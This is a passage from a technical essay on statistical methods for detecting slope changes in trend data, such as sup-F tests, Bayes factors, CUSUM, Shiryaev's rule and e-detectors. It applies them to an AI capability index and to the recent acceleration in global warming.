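| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is another score for fit minus complexity, and lower is better for both. Epoch AI did not publish the residual sums of squares. They follow from the published model scores, and their ratio also follows from the AIC values. For *k* parameters, AIC is *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*, so

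$$48.8-43.6=17\ln\frac{\text{RSS}_0}{\text{RSS}_1}-4$$

This gives a ratio of about 1.72, or 1.71 without the rounding. A bend at a given date adds only one parameter, the new slope, which brings the total to three. The F-statistic is therefore (1.71 − 1) × (17 − 3), or about 10.

Andrews's 5% critical value is 8.68 with 15% trimming and 9.71 with 5% trimming, so a test statistic of 10 is just above the critical value for 10% trimming. However, Hansen showed that the standard tables can be wrong when the data have a trend.

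For a bent line, the tables are wrong in two ways. F changes slowly as the bend moves, so 5,000 candidate dates provide far fewer separate chances of a false alarm than the tables assume. In a long series, the correct 5% limit would be about 6.7. But with 17 points the estimate of the noise is poor, which raises the limit to about 9.3. These figures come from Hotelling's tube formula, a geometric approximation for the largest of many related statistics, applied to the 17 release dates. The two errors happen to nearly cancel, and the p-value is about 0.04.

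That calculation assumes independent noise of constant size. The early scores are noisier than the later ones, so a fixed-regressor bootstrap would be safer. Econometricians have also designed tests for breaks like this one, where the slope changes but the line does not jump. Doornik (2022) derives the distribution for both short and long series, so analysts don't need to rely on tables. *Simple, Robust and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis* presents tests that stay valid under different kinds of noise.

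The Bayes factor comes from the same ratio of 1.71. Raised to the power of 17/2, this ratio gives 98, so the data are 98 times more probable under the best-fitting bend than under a straight line. BIC divides this by √17 for the extra slope and again for the break date, which gives the 5.7 that Epoch AI reports. The posterior probability of a break is then 85% if the prior odds are even, 59% if they are 4 to 1 against a break, and 39% if they are 9 to 1 against.

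A Bayes factor of 5.7 is about twice the maximum of 2.9 that the bound allows for a p-value of 0.04. The excess comes from BIC's approximate penalties for the date and the slope. The likelihood ratio stays above half its peak for bends from about January to July 2024, and its average over all the candidate dates is 19. Using this average in place of BIC's penalty for the date, and dividing by √17 for the slope, gives a Bayes factor of about 4.7. BIC's penalty for the slope is also too lenient for such a short series. An exact calculation, with a prior under which slope changes are typically about 7 points a year, gives about 2.9, and much wider or narrower priors give less.

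| How to calculate the Bayes factor | Bayes factor | From even odds | From 4 to 1 against | From 9 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC, as published | 5.7 | 85% | 59% | 39% |
| Average over dates, BIC penalty for the slope | 4.7 | 82% | 54% | 34% |
| Average over dates, exact prior of about 7 points a year | 2.9 | 74% | 42% | 24% |
| The same prior, speed-ups only | 5.4 | 84% | 57% | 38% |

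The last row can exceed the bound because the p-value of 0.04 also counts slowdowns. Every row favours a break, but none strongly. The prior odds matter more than the method of calculation.

Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the resamples. This share mainly measures how much the result depends on particular models, not the probability of a break. By the tube formula, a bent line would have the better BIC in up to about one in six steady trends with these release dates, because the BIC penalty is fairly small for 17 points.

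The resampling is more useful for showing how uncertain the estimates are. Its 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The date is so uncertain partly because only two models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, set records between March 2022 and the estimated break. A Bayesian calculation with equal prior probabilities for all dates gives a similar but somewhat later range, from the summer of 2023 to late 2024. The first range ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the second includes months before that release. The timing is therefore little evidence that reasoning models alone caused the break, though it does not rule out that they contributed.

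Ho and colleagues had earlier found a break in April 2024 with a slightly larger speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the doubling they required to report an acceleration. On the ECI's present scale, their slopes are about 8.4 points a year before the break and 16.4 after it. The agreement is reassuring about the calculations, but it adds little evidence for the break because the two analyses use largely the same models and benchmarks.

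### Using and reporting both methods

The sup-F test is better for controlling false alarms, because an analyst who checks many benchmarks can set the false-alarm rate in advance without deciding how common or how large breaks are. The Bayes factor is better for telling a steady trend from uninformative data. A Bayes factor well below 1 is evidence for a steady trend, and one near 1 means the data are uninformative, whereas a high p-value could mean either. Forecasters also need the probability of a break, which only the Bayesian method provides.

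Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, propose a way to combine the two approaches. Before seeing the data, the analyst reports the test's power divided by its false-alarm rate, which shows how informative an alarm would be, and afterwards reports the Bayes factor. If growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, a 5% test on 17 points with this much noise would detect the break a little over half the time. An alarm would then be about 11 times as likely with the break as without it. The actual data gave a Bayes factor of about 3 to 6, so they were less informative than a typical alarm.

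A useful report gives the size of the change first, then both measures of evidence and the assumptions behind each. For the ECI, it could give an estimated 85% increase in the growth rate, with a 90% interval from 30% to 210%, and note that the break probably came between early 2023 and late 2024. It would then give the p-value of about 0.04, explain how the test accounts for the search over possible break dates, and list the Bayes factors for several priors.

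## How many releases it takes to see a break

Epoch AI dated a break to April 2024, but the evidence for it was still modest after 20 more months of data. How long a break takes to detect depends on the size of the change, the noise in the scores, the number of releases and the standard of proof. The formulas below relate these four. They assume that the noise is independent from one score to the next. If it drifts instead, evidence grows more slowly.

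### Evidence for a mean shift

Suppose a series used to vary around an average of μ and now varies around μ + *d*, with noise of standard deviation *s*. If the analyst knows all three numbers, a new value *y* adds this much to the logarithm of the Bayes factor for a shift:

$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid\text{shift})}{p(y\mid\text{no shift})}=\frac{d}{s^2}\left(y-\mu-\frac d2\right)$$

A value above the midpoint between the two averages counts in favour of a shift, and a value below it counts against one. After a real shift, *y* is μ + *d* on average, so the expected evidence from each observation is

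$$\frac{d^2}{2s^2}$$

One unit of this evidence multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7. An analyst who starts with odds of 99 to 1 against a shift and wants odds of 19 to 1 in favour (a posterior probability of 95%) has to multiply the odds by 99 × 19 = 1,881. This takes about 7.5 units, the natural logarithm of 1,881. Collecting that much evidence takes about 15 observations if the shift is as large as the noise, 4 if it is twice as large, and 60 if it is half as large.

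If there was no shift, evidence against a shift of size *s* builds up at the same average rate. Someone who starts at even odds can expect to reach 19 to 1 against it after about 6 observations.

The actual wait varies a lot by chance. When the expected evidence is *E* units, the actual evidence has a standard deviation of √(2*E*), which is 3.9 when *E* is 7.5. After 15 observations, about half of all real shifts of size *s* will still be below the target. To have an 80% chance of being past it, the analyst needs 11.6 expected units, or 23 observations.

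A short history also slows detection, because the analyst has to estimate the old average. With *n*₀ observations before the shift and *n* after it, the evidence is only as strong as it would be from this many new observations and a known average:

$$\frac{n_0\,n}{n_0+n}$$

An analyst with 30 earlier observations needs 30 new ones to get as much evidence as 15 new ones would give if the baseline were known exactly. No amount of new data would provide that much evidence if there were only 15 earlier observations.

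### Comparing the speed of the two methods

The same units can describe a sup-F test. At the true break date, the F-statistic behaves roughly like the square of a normal variable with a mean of √(2*E*) and a standard deviation of 1. With slightly less than 15% trimming, the 5% limit is about 8.9. For 80% power, the mean has to exceed the square root of that limit by 0.84 standard deviations:

$$\sqrt{2E}=\sqrt{8.9}+0.84=3.82,\qquad E=7.3$$

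For each of several standards of proof, the table lists the evidence and the number of observations after the shift needed for an 80% chance of meeting it.

| Standard of proof | Units needed | Observations if *d* = 2*s* | If *d* = *s* | If *d* = *s*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% posterior, from even odds | 5.8 | 3 | 12 | 47 |
| Sup-F test at the 5% level | 7.3 | 4 | 15 | 59 |
| 95% posterior, from 4 to 1 against | 7.6 | 4 | 15 | 61 |
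| Sup-F test at the 1% level | 9.5 | 5 | 19 | 76 |
| 95% posterior, from 99 to 1 against | 11.6 | 6 | 23 | 93 |

A 5% sup-F test detects a break about as quickly as a Bayesian analysis that starts with odds of 4 to 1 against one. Changing the prior odds from even to 99 to 1 against doubles the wait, while moving the sup-F test from the 5% to the 1% level lengthens it by about 30%. Speed therefore depends more on thresholds and priors than on the method. If a Bayesian analysis detects a break months before a sup-F test, the only reason may be that its prior odds were more favorable to a break.

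The comparison slightly favours the Bayesian method because its rows assume a known break date and size, while the sup-F limit already allows for the search over dates. Spreading the prior over ten possible dates would reduce the evidence for a break by up to 2.3 units (the natural logarithm of 10), and not knowing the size would reduce it somewhat more.

### Evidence for a slope change

When a trend steepens without a jump, the first few scores lie barely above the old line. If the slope rises by *D* points a year, a model released *t* years after the break should be *Dt* points above the old trend, so it adds an expected (*Dt*)²/(2*s*²) units. Adding this up over *T* years with *r* releases a year gives

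$$E\approx\int_0^T r\,\frac{(Dt)^2}{2s^2}\,dt=\frac{D^2\,r\,T^3}{6\,s^2}$$

The evidence grows with the cube of time, so waiting twice as long provides eight times as much.

For the ECI, the slope rose by 7.1 points a year, 17 models set records in four years (*r* = 4.25), and the scores typically lay about 2.85 points from the bent line. With these numbers, *E* is about 4.4 × *T*³, which reaches 7.5 units after 1.2 years. The next table shows the evidence after each release, assuming that releases are evenly spaced and the break falls midway between two of them.

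| Release after the break | Months since the break | Expected points above the old trend | Units added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3rd | 7.1 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 4th | 9.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 12.7 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 6th | 15.5 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 12.3 |

The first two releases after a break provide almost no evidence of it, and the fifth provides about half of the evidence accumulated by then. The index alone is not enough to detect a break of this size within six months of its start.

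The calculation assumes that the analyst tests the scores themselves. Subtracting each record from the next to get the gains turns the slope change into a mean shift of about 1.7 points per release, but it also raises the standard deviation of the noise from 2.85 to about 4. The mean-shift formula then gives a wait of 88 releases, or 21 years. This is far too long because the formula treats the gains as independent, when a score that is too high makes one gain too large and the next too small. Accounting for this cancellation brings the wait back to 1.2 years. Testing the scores directly is simpler, provided the noise comes from measurement and not from real swings in the rate of progress.

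Even so, 1.2 years is a best case, because it treats the old trend as known. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the old slope from the data, and a straight line fitted to the whole series will tilt to absorb part of the bend. If the series has *A* years of evenly spaced data before the break, the formula becomes

$$E\approx\frac{D^2\,r}{6\,s^2}\left(\frac{A\,T}{A+T}\right)^3$$

The ECI data begin about 2.3 years before April 2024. With that much history, reaching 7.5 units takes about 2.5 years instead of 1.2. It would take 1.4 years with ten years of history and would be impossible with less than 1.2.

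The formula predicts about 3.8 units by the end of Epoch AI's data. The best-fitting bend made the data 98 times more probable than a straight line did, or 4.6 units. The two figures agree only roughly, because the real releases were unevenly spaced and the best-fitting bend always benefits a little from chance. But their agreement suggests that the modest evidence for the 2024 break is about what a real break of that size should have produced by then.

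### The *Rosetta Stone* simulations

Ho and colleagues found a much shorter delay when they tested a detection rule on simulated data. In their simulations, capability rose steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities from the scores, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. They counted the acceleration as detected if this ratio passed a threshold.

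With moderate noise, this rule detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise eightfold, from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline, made the delay 4.1 times longer on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when a quarter did.

The formula for a known trend explains most of the gap between two or three months and 1.2 years. One of their example settings has 600 models over ten years, noise of 0.05 on their original scale, and growth of about 0.55 units a year. The ECI's figures are directly comparable once converted to the same scale.

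| Quantity | ECI around the 2024 break | Simulated series | How many times shorter this makes the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 4.25 | 60 | 2.4 |
| Noise | 0.12 units | 0.05 units | 1.8 |
| Added slope | 0.30 units a year | 0.55 units a year | 1.5 |

Together these differences shorten the delay by a factor of 6.5, from 1.2 years to 2.2 months. The 60 releases include models that set no record. If only a third of the releases set records, the delay would be 3.2 months. The formula also predicts the effect of noise well. In the formula, the delay grows with the noise to the power of two-thirds, so 8 times as much noise makes the delay 4 times as long.

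The formula predicts that an eightfold acceleration should show up in little more than a quarter of the time a doubling needs, but in the simulations the size of the acceleration hardly affected how long detection took. This is probably because noise triggered many of the rule's early reports, and the noise is the same whatever the size of the break.

The false-alarm rates support this explanation. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady trends, the rule falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. At the average rate, even if the rule caught every real break, an alarm would have a Bayes factor of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, and would raise a 1% prior probability of a break to about 2.6%.

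The rule ignores how uncertain a recent slope is. With 60 frontier models a year and the example noise, a slope fitted to the three months after a known break date has a standard error of about 0.09 units a year, so noise would almost never make a steady slope of 0.55 look doubled. With only one month of data, the standard error is 0.46, and about 12% of steady trends would look doubled. Searching over many recent dates makes this more likely. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look. Their result shows that a dense, precise series could reveal a doubling within months, but it doesn't show that today's frontier series can.

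### A dispute over global warming

Climate scientists have similarly argued about whether a trend recently became steeper. Global temperature has risen by roughly 0.2°C a decade since the 1970s, and 2023 and 2024 were the hottest years on record. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) looked for a change of slope in four temperature series up to 2023 and found none after the 1970s.

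In HadCRUT, one of the four series, the most likely break after 1970 was in 2012, when the slope rose 53%, from 0.019 to 0.029°C a year. For each possible date, Beaulieu and colleagues divided the change in slope by its standard error. The largest result was 1.53, below the 5% limit of 3.11 that they obtained by simulating 100,000 series with no break. The squares of these numbers, 2.3 and 9.7, are on the scale of an F-statistic. The slope would have had to more than double for the test to detect a break.

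They also calculated how large an increase would be detectable in later years. For a break in 2010, the slope has to rise by at least 84% to be detectable with data up to 2024, 58% with data up to 2030, and 39% with data up to 2040. Starting from the 84% figure and 40 years of earlier data, the formula that includes the length of the history gives almost the same results, 58% for 2030 and 40% for 2040.

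In their 2026 paper *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf applied the same kind of test and reached the opposite conclusion. They first removed the estimated effects of El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions, and changes in the sun's output. Each of these is measured separately, so they could estimate how strongly and after what delay global temperature responds to it, then subtract that response.

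On the original data, their test fell short of 95% confidence even with 2024 included. On the adjusted data, it found a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five series. The extra year therefore does not explain the reversal. Without 2023 and 2024, however, the test reached 95% confidence in only two of the five adjusted series.

Triacca and Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, ran a sup-F test on both versions of the same five series, using a more detailed model of how each month's noise depends on earlier months.

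| Series | p-value before the adjustment | p-value after it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 0.068 | 0.000003 |
| NOAA | 0.037 | 0.000004 |
| HadCRUT | 0.288 | 0.004 |
| Berkeley Earth | 0.199 | 0.004 |
| ERA5 | 0.098 | 0.00008 |

The exact p-values may be inaccurate because Triacca and Pasini rely on Andrews's limits, which can be wrong for data with a trend. Any such error would be much too small to explain the difference between the columns.

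Less noise is only part of the reason for the contrast. In the adjusted HadCRUT series, warming rose from 0.18 to 0.34°C a decade, an increase of 0.16, compared with the 0.10 that Beaulieu and colleagues estimated from the original data. Because the F-value grows with the square of the change, this larger increase would by itself raise their F-value from 2.3 to about 6. That is still below the limit, so the reduction in noise was necessary too. But because the adjustment changes the estimated slope as well as the scatter, it has to be right about both.

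Critics have focused on this point. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests leave out the uncertainty of the adjustment itself. Interviewed for *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather called removing El Niño "more of an art than a science" and doubted that one can confidently put recent warming at 0.35°C a decade rather than 0.27°C. *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming* (2026) also concludes that warming is accelerating, but finds it unclear how much the El Niño and solar data help.

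Estimating the trend and the natural influences together can include more of this uncertainty. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) did this for El Niño and the sun, using curved trends and data up to 2025. A single test on the full period found acceleration in all five series at the 5% level. The case for faster warming is therefore fairly strong, though Foster and Rahmstorf's 99% probably overstates it. The new rate is less certain than the fact that it rose. Beaulieu told Tandon that the agreement across five series was reassuring but that the acceleration might prove temporary.

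That agreement is weaker evidence than five separate confirmations would be, because all five series measure the same planet with the same El Niños. If an adjustment leaves some of El Niño's warmth in one series, it will probably do so in all five.

The choice of threshold also matters. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) maps when the posterior probability of acceleration first passed 50% and 90% in each part of the world, with the earliest signals at high latitudes. Passing 50% means little if the prior treats speed-ups and slowdowns as equally likely, because the probability then starts at 50% and would be above it about half the time even if the trend were steady.

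### What shortens the delay

The slope-change formula shows how much each improvement could help. The table starts from the ECI's best case of 1.2 years, or about 14 months.

| Change | Months to reach 7.5 units |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| Twice as many releases | 11.4 |
| Four times as many releases | 9.0 |
| Half the noise | 9.0 |
| A second series, equally good and independent | 11.4 |
| A second series whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first | 13.1 |

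Halving the noise helps as much as quadrupling the number of releases. Analysts can enlarge the sample by including more existing models, for example by using all the main named releases instead of only the frontier series. The gain would be smaller than the formula suggests if the extra models scatter more widely around the trend, or if several are variants of one model and share its errors.

Better measurement also helps only up to a point, because some of the scatter comes from real differences between models. The published intervals for recent models on the ECI suggest measurement errors of about 2 points. If the total scatter is 2.85 points, removing all measurement error would leave about 2 points of scatter and shorten the delay by only a fifth. Longer and harder tasks could help more on the time horizon, where the intervals for the newest models are much wider.

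A third approach, suggested by the warming dispute, is to measure known sources of noise and subtract their effects. For AI, these include the prompt, the software that lets a model use tools, and how much computing the model may use while answering. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores often depend heavily on these settings, and that the results they gathered from outside sources generally do not use the same settings for every model. Epoch AI has called for evaluation infrastructure that would make scores directly comparable.

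Some of these adjustments could remove the change the analyst is looking for. El Niño comes and goes, so subtracting its effect leaves the long-term trend in place. But the computing a model uses while answering is part of how reasoning models improved, so an analyst who subtracts its effect would be testing only whether progress sped up for reasons other than longer reasoning.

Several series can reveal a break sooner than one if their errors are mostly independent. A second series built from different models and kinds of tasks would therefore add more evidence than another index based on the same benchmarks. It would also help show whether an acceleration extended across models and tasks.

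Finally, Beaulieu and colleagues point out that a smaller change is detectable if outside evidence, such as satellites or climate models, indicates in advance when it should have begun. In their example, knowing the date lowers the limit from 3.11 to 2.01 and roughly halves the evidence needed for 80% power, which shortens the wait for a slope change by about a fifth. For AI, the date could come from a company's announcement of a new training method, as long as the analyst fixes the date in advance.

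## Testing again each time a model is released

Most people who follow AI progress add each new model to the series, rerun the test, and report a break when the result becomes significant. But the 5% false-alarm rate of a standard test applies to a single test. Someone who runs twenty tests, each on independent data, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

### How quickly false alarms build up

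Repeated tests on a growing series overlap, because each one includes all the earlier data. If a series looks steady today, it will probably still look steady after the next release, so the false-alarm rate rises more slowly than the 64% figure implies. The statistician Klim McPherson gave doctors the figures for clinical trials in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that ten tests on accumulating data raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Twenty tests raise it to about 25%. The increase is smaller if the series is already long when monitoring begins, because one more point then barely changes the result.

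But the rate keeps rising. In *Monitoring Structural Change*, Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out that anyone who repeats a one-time test after every new observation will eventually report a nonexistent break with probability one. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum of *n* independent noise terms repeatedly reaches about √(2*n* ln ln *n*) times their standard deviation. A test statistic divides this sum by √*n*, so it repeatedly reaches about √(2 ln ln *n*), which eventually exceeds any fixed limit. This value grows extremely slowly, so with five releases a year the 20% matters much more than the eventual certainty of a false alarm.

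McPherson's remedy was a stricter significance threshold for every test. With ten tests, a threshold of 1.07% for each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The analyst has to fix the number and timing of the tests in advance. Testing again only when an impressive model comes out is also a form of selection, because the timing then depends on high scores.

### Two more quarters

Suppose the index in the twelve-quarter example goes on to gain 5 and then 4 points. The table shows the results of testing after each of the last four quarters. Each test uses the BIC approximation for the Bayes factor and averages over every possible break date with at least three quarters on each side.

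| Quarter | Gain | Sup-F | Bayes factor | Posterior from even odds | From 4 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 51% | 21% |
| 12 | 4 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 65% | 32% |
| 13 | 5 | 11.1 | 5.8 | 85% | 59% |
| 14 | 4 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 90% | 69% |

The most likely break still comes after quarter 8. The sup-F of 13.0 is above Andrews's 1% limit, about 11.6 for this trimming. Shuffling the gains is again a better check for such a short series. Between 1.6% and 4.0% of all orderings of the fourteen gains produce a sup-F at least this large. An analyst who had planned a single test after quarter 14 could therefore report a break at the 5% level, but one who had planned ten tests could not, because the p-value is above McPherson's 1.07% limit.

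The Bayes factor of 8.8 is also somewhat too high. The exact formula, with a typical shift of 1.2 points, gives 3.7. The posterior probability of a break is then 79% if the prior odds were even, and 48% if they were 4 to 1 against. If the analyst had decided beforehand to consider only speed-ups, the Bayes factor would be about 7.

### Boundaries that rise over time

Chu and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed limit with one that rises as data arrive. Their CUSUM monitoring procedure (CUSUM is short for "cumulative sum") works roughly as follows:

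1. Estimate the average and the noise from a calibration period.
2. Forecast each new value from all the earlier ones, and divide the forecast error by its standard deviation.
3. Add up these scaled errors.
4. Report a break if the sum crosses the boundary.

For a calibration period of *m* observations, a common boundary at observation *n* is

$$\sqrt{n\left(5.99+\ln\frac{n}{m}\right)}$$

In a long series, a steady trend has at most a 5% chance of crossing this line in either direction, however long the monitoring lasts. Knorre, Wagner and Grupe (2020) note in *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions* that methods of this type require a calibration period that is known or assumed to contain no break. This limits their use for AI, where the series are short and may already have broken in 2024.

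If the analyst calibrates on the first eight quarters of the example, the sum after quarter 14 is 7.6, below the boundary of 9.6, so there is no alarm yet. If every later gain were 4 points, the alarm would come in quarter 21, thirteen quarters after the shift. The test is slow partly because it limits false alarms however long monitoring continues. The new, higher gains also enter the forecasts, which makes later errors smaller. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) developed tests that use only a moving window of recent data, which compared favourably in simulations with Chu and colleagues' test of recursive estimates when the change came late.

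### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page had introduced a different CUSUM in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). It is faster but requires the analyst to specify the averages before and after the change. Suppose the old average is 2 and the expected new one is 4. Each quarter, the analyst adds the gain minus the midpoint, 3, to a running total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+y_t-3)$$

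In the first eight quarters the total never exceeds 1. It then develops as follows.

| Quarter | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm sounds in quarter 13, five quarters after the shift. Without the reset to zero, a long steady period would build up a large negative total, which a real break would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm.

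With a noise variance of 1.4, each point on the running total adds 1.43 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the most favourable starting date. Gary Lorden used this relationship in 1971 to prove that no rule does appreciably better than CUSUM when false alarms are rare. He compared only rules with the same average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm if nothing changes, and judged them by their average delay in detecting a change under the least favourable change date and earlier data. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard.

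Both results assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the data before and after the change. In the example, the old average of 2 is an estimate from eight quarters and has a standard error of about 0.42. The next table uses a standard approximation to show how the average run length depends on the true value.

| True old average | Alarm at 3 | Alarm at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 360 quarters | 6,300 quarters |
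| 2.42 (one standard error higher) | 70 quarters | 400 quarters |
| 2.84 (two standard errors higher) | 20 quarters | 50 quarters |

If the old average was 2, an alarm threshold of 3 would be better for most purposes, because the alarm would have sounded in quarter 11 and would sound falsely only about once in 90 years. But if the old average was 2.84, the same threshold would produce a false alarm about every five years. An error in the baseline can therefore matter much more than the choice between an optimal rule and a good one.

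### Shiryaev's rule

Albert Shiryaev worked out the Bayesian counterpart in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (1963). He assumed that if the change has not happened yet, it has the same probability *p* of happening in each period. Let *L* be how many times more probable the newest gain is under the new average than under the old one. The odds *O* that a change has occurred are then

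$$O_t=L_t\,\frac{O_{t-1}+p}{1-p}$$

The analyst raises an alarm when the posterior probability of a break passes a chosen level. If the prior and the distributions before and after the break are right, this rule has the shortest average delay among all rules with the same false-alarm probability. With a 95% level, the false-alarm probability is at most 5%, because the posterior probability that nothing has changed is at most 5% when the alarm is raised.

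With *p* at 2% a quarter, the probability of a change in the example is 10% after quarter 10, 70% after quarter 11, 91% after quarter 12 and 99.4% after quarter 13. An alarm set at 95% sounds in quarter 13, as does the CUSUM alarm set at 5. Starting from even odds, the averaged Bayes factor gives a probability of only 85% after the same quarter. Shiryaev's calculation gives a higher probability, despite its much lower prior, because it treats the old average, the new average and the noise as known.

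### Tracking the length of the current run

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that doesn't require the analyst to know the new average. It tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change, by keeping a probability for every possible value. Each new observation either extends the current run or ends it, and the probability that the run ends is called the hazard. If changes come every 50 observations on average, and their timing doesn't depend on when the last one happened, the hazard is 2%.

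The analyst first calculates how probable *x* was for each possible run length, using only the data from that run. The joint probability of a longer run and all the data is then

$$P(r_t=r_{t-1}+1,\;x_{1:t})=P(r_{t-1},\;x_{1:t-1})\;P(x_t\mid r_{t-1})\;(1-H)$$

The joint probability of a change is the sum over all the old run lengths, multiplied by *H* instead of 1 − *H*:

$$P(r_t=0,\;x_{1:t})=\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(r_{t-1},\;x_{1:t-1})\;P(x_t\mid r_{t-1})\;H$$

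Dividing each result by their total gives the updated probabilities.

Suppose that after quarter 12 the analyst gives a 60% probability to a run of twelve quarters, meaning no break, and 40% to a run of four. The forecast for quarter 13 is 2.67 under the long run and 4 under the short one. The actual gain is 5. With a noise variance of 1.4 and an allowance for the uncertainty of each average, that gain has a probability density of 0.054 under the long run and 0.227 under the short one. After the update, the probabilities are 26% for the long run, 72% for the short run, and 2% for a change just after quarter 13.

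With a constant hazard, that last figure equals the hazard whatever the data, so the probability of a zero run length will not jump when a break occurs. A better signal is the total probability that the current run began after some fixed date, such as the end of the calibration period. Forecasters can also average their predictions over the run lengths, as they would over possible break dates.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, three years of daily share returns, and a century of coal-mining disasters. For the first two datasets, they set the average run between breaks to 250 observations. With five scores a year, that setting would imply one break every 50 years, so an analyst has to choose a new hazard for a capability index.

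### E-detectors

The rules of Page and Shiryaev, and most versions of Adams and MacKay's, need a specific probability distribution for the data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, replaced it with a weaker condition. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence, *M*, whose average stays at or below the average number of observations if nothing has changed, whatever rule the analyst uses to stop:

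$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

Here τ is the time at which the analyst stops. If the alarm sounds when *M* reaches 1,000, then *M* is at least 1,000 at that moment, so the average time to a false alarm must be at least 1,000 observations.

The same inequality also limits false alarms over twenty looks. If the analyst stops at the first alarm or after twenty looks, whichever comes first, the average of *M* at that point is at most 20 across steady series. *M* therefore reaches 400 in at most 5% of them. In general, setting the alarm level to the number of planned looks divided by the acceptable false-alarm rate keeps false alarms within that rate.

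A simple e-detector for an increase in the average gain is

$$M_t=L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1),\qquad L_t=\exp\!\left(\lambda\,(y_t-\mu_0)-\frac{\lambda^2 s^2}{2}\right)$$

Here μ₀ is the highest old average the analyst wants to allow for, *s*² is the noise variance, and λ is the expected increase divided by *s*². With normal noise, *L* is the usual likelihood ratio. The guarantee also covers other distributions whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance *s*², as long as the expected gain, given the past, never exceeds μ₀. The gains need not be independent or identically distributed.

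An analyst can therefore put the uncertainty about the baseline directly into μ₀. The table shows *M* for the example, with an expected new average of 4 and a noise variance of 1.4.

| Highest old average allowed | Quarter 11 | Quarter 12 | Quarter 13 | Quarter 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 110 | 462 | 8,069 | 33,673 |
| 2.42 | 29 | 73 | 555 | 1,357 |
| 2.84 | 11 | 19 | 76 | 124 |

With an alarm level of 400, the alarm sounds in quarter 12 if the analyst uses the average of 2 without a margin, and in quarter 13 with a margin of one standard error. With a margin of two standard errors, it has not sounded by quarter 14. This last row is the safest, and it is consistent with the exact Bayes factor, by which the fourteen quarters are suggestive but not conclusive.

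If the new average is unknown, the analyst can calculate several e-detectors, each for a different increase, and use their mean, which is also an e-detector. Shin and colleagues also describe a stricter version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. This version takes longer to detect later breaks, and the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the break.

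They demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's winning and losing margins, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the old average margin was at most −1. The alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. Detection took dozens of games, which a team plays in a few months. A capability index would need many years to collect as many scores, so weaker assumptions have a real drawback here.

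### Whether Bayesian monitoring is immune to repeated looks

Some Bayesians argue that they can look at the data as often as they like. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) shows that people mean three different things by this.

One meaning is that the posterior does not depend on why the analyst stopped. Given the fourteen gains and a fixed prior, it is the same whether the analyst planned to stop after fourteen quarters or stopped because the last two looked exciting. This is correct, but we cannot infer from it how often the analyst will be wrong.

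Another meaning is calibration. Suppose an analyst begins at even odds and stops when the Bayes factor is 10. Every dataset that gives a Bayes factor of 10 is, by definition, ten times as probable with a break as without one. Adding up the probabilities of all the datasets that could have led to this stop leaves the ratio at ten, so about 91% of such reports will be right, regardless of the stopping rule.

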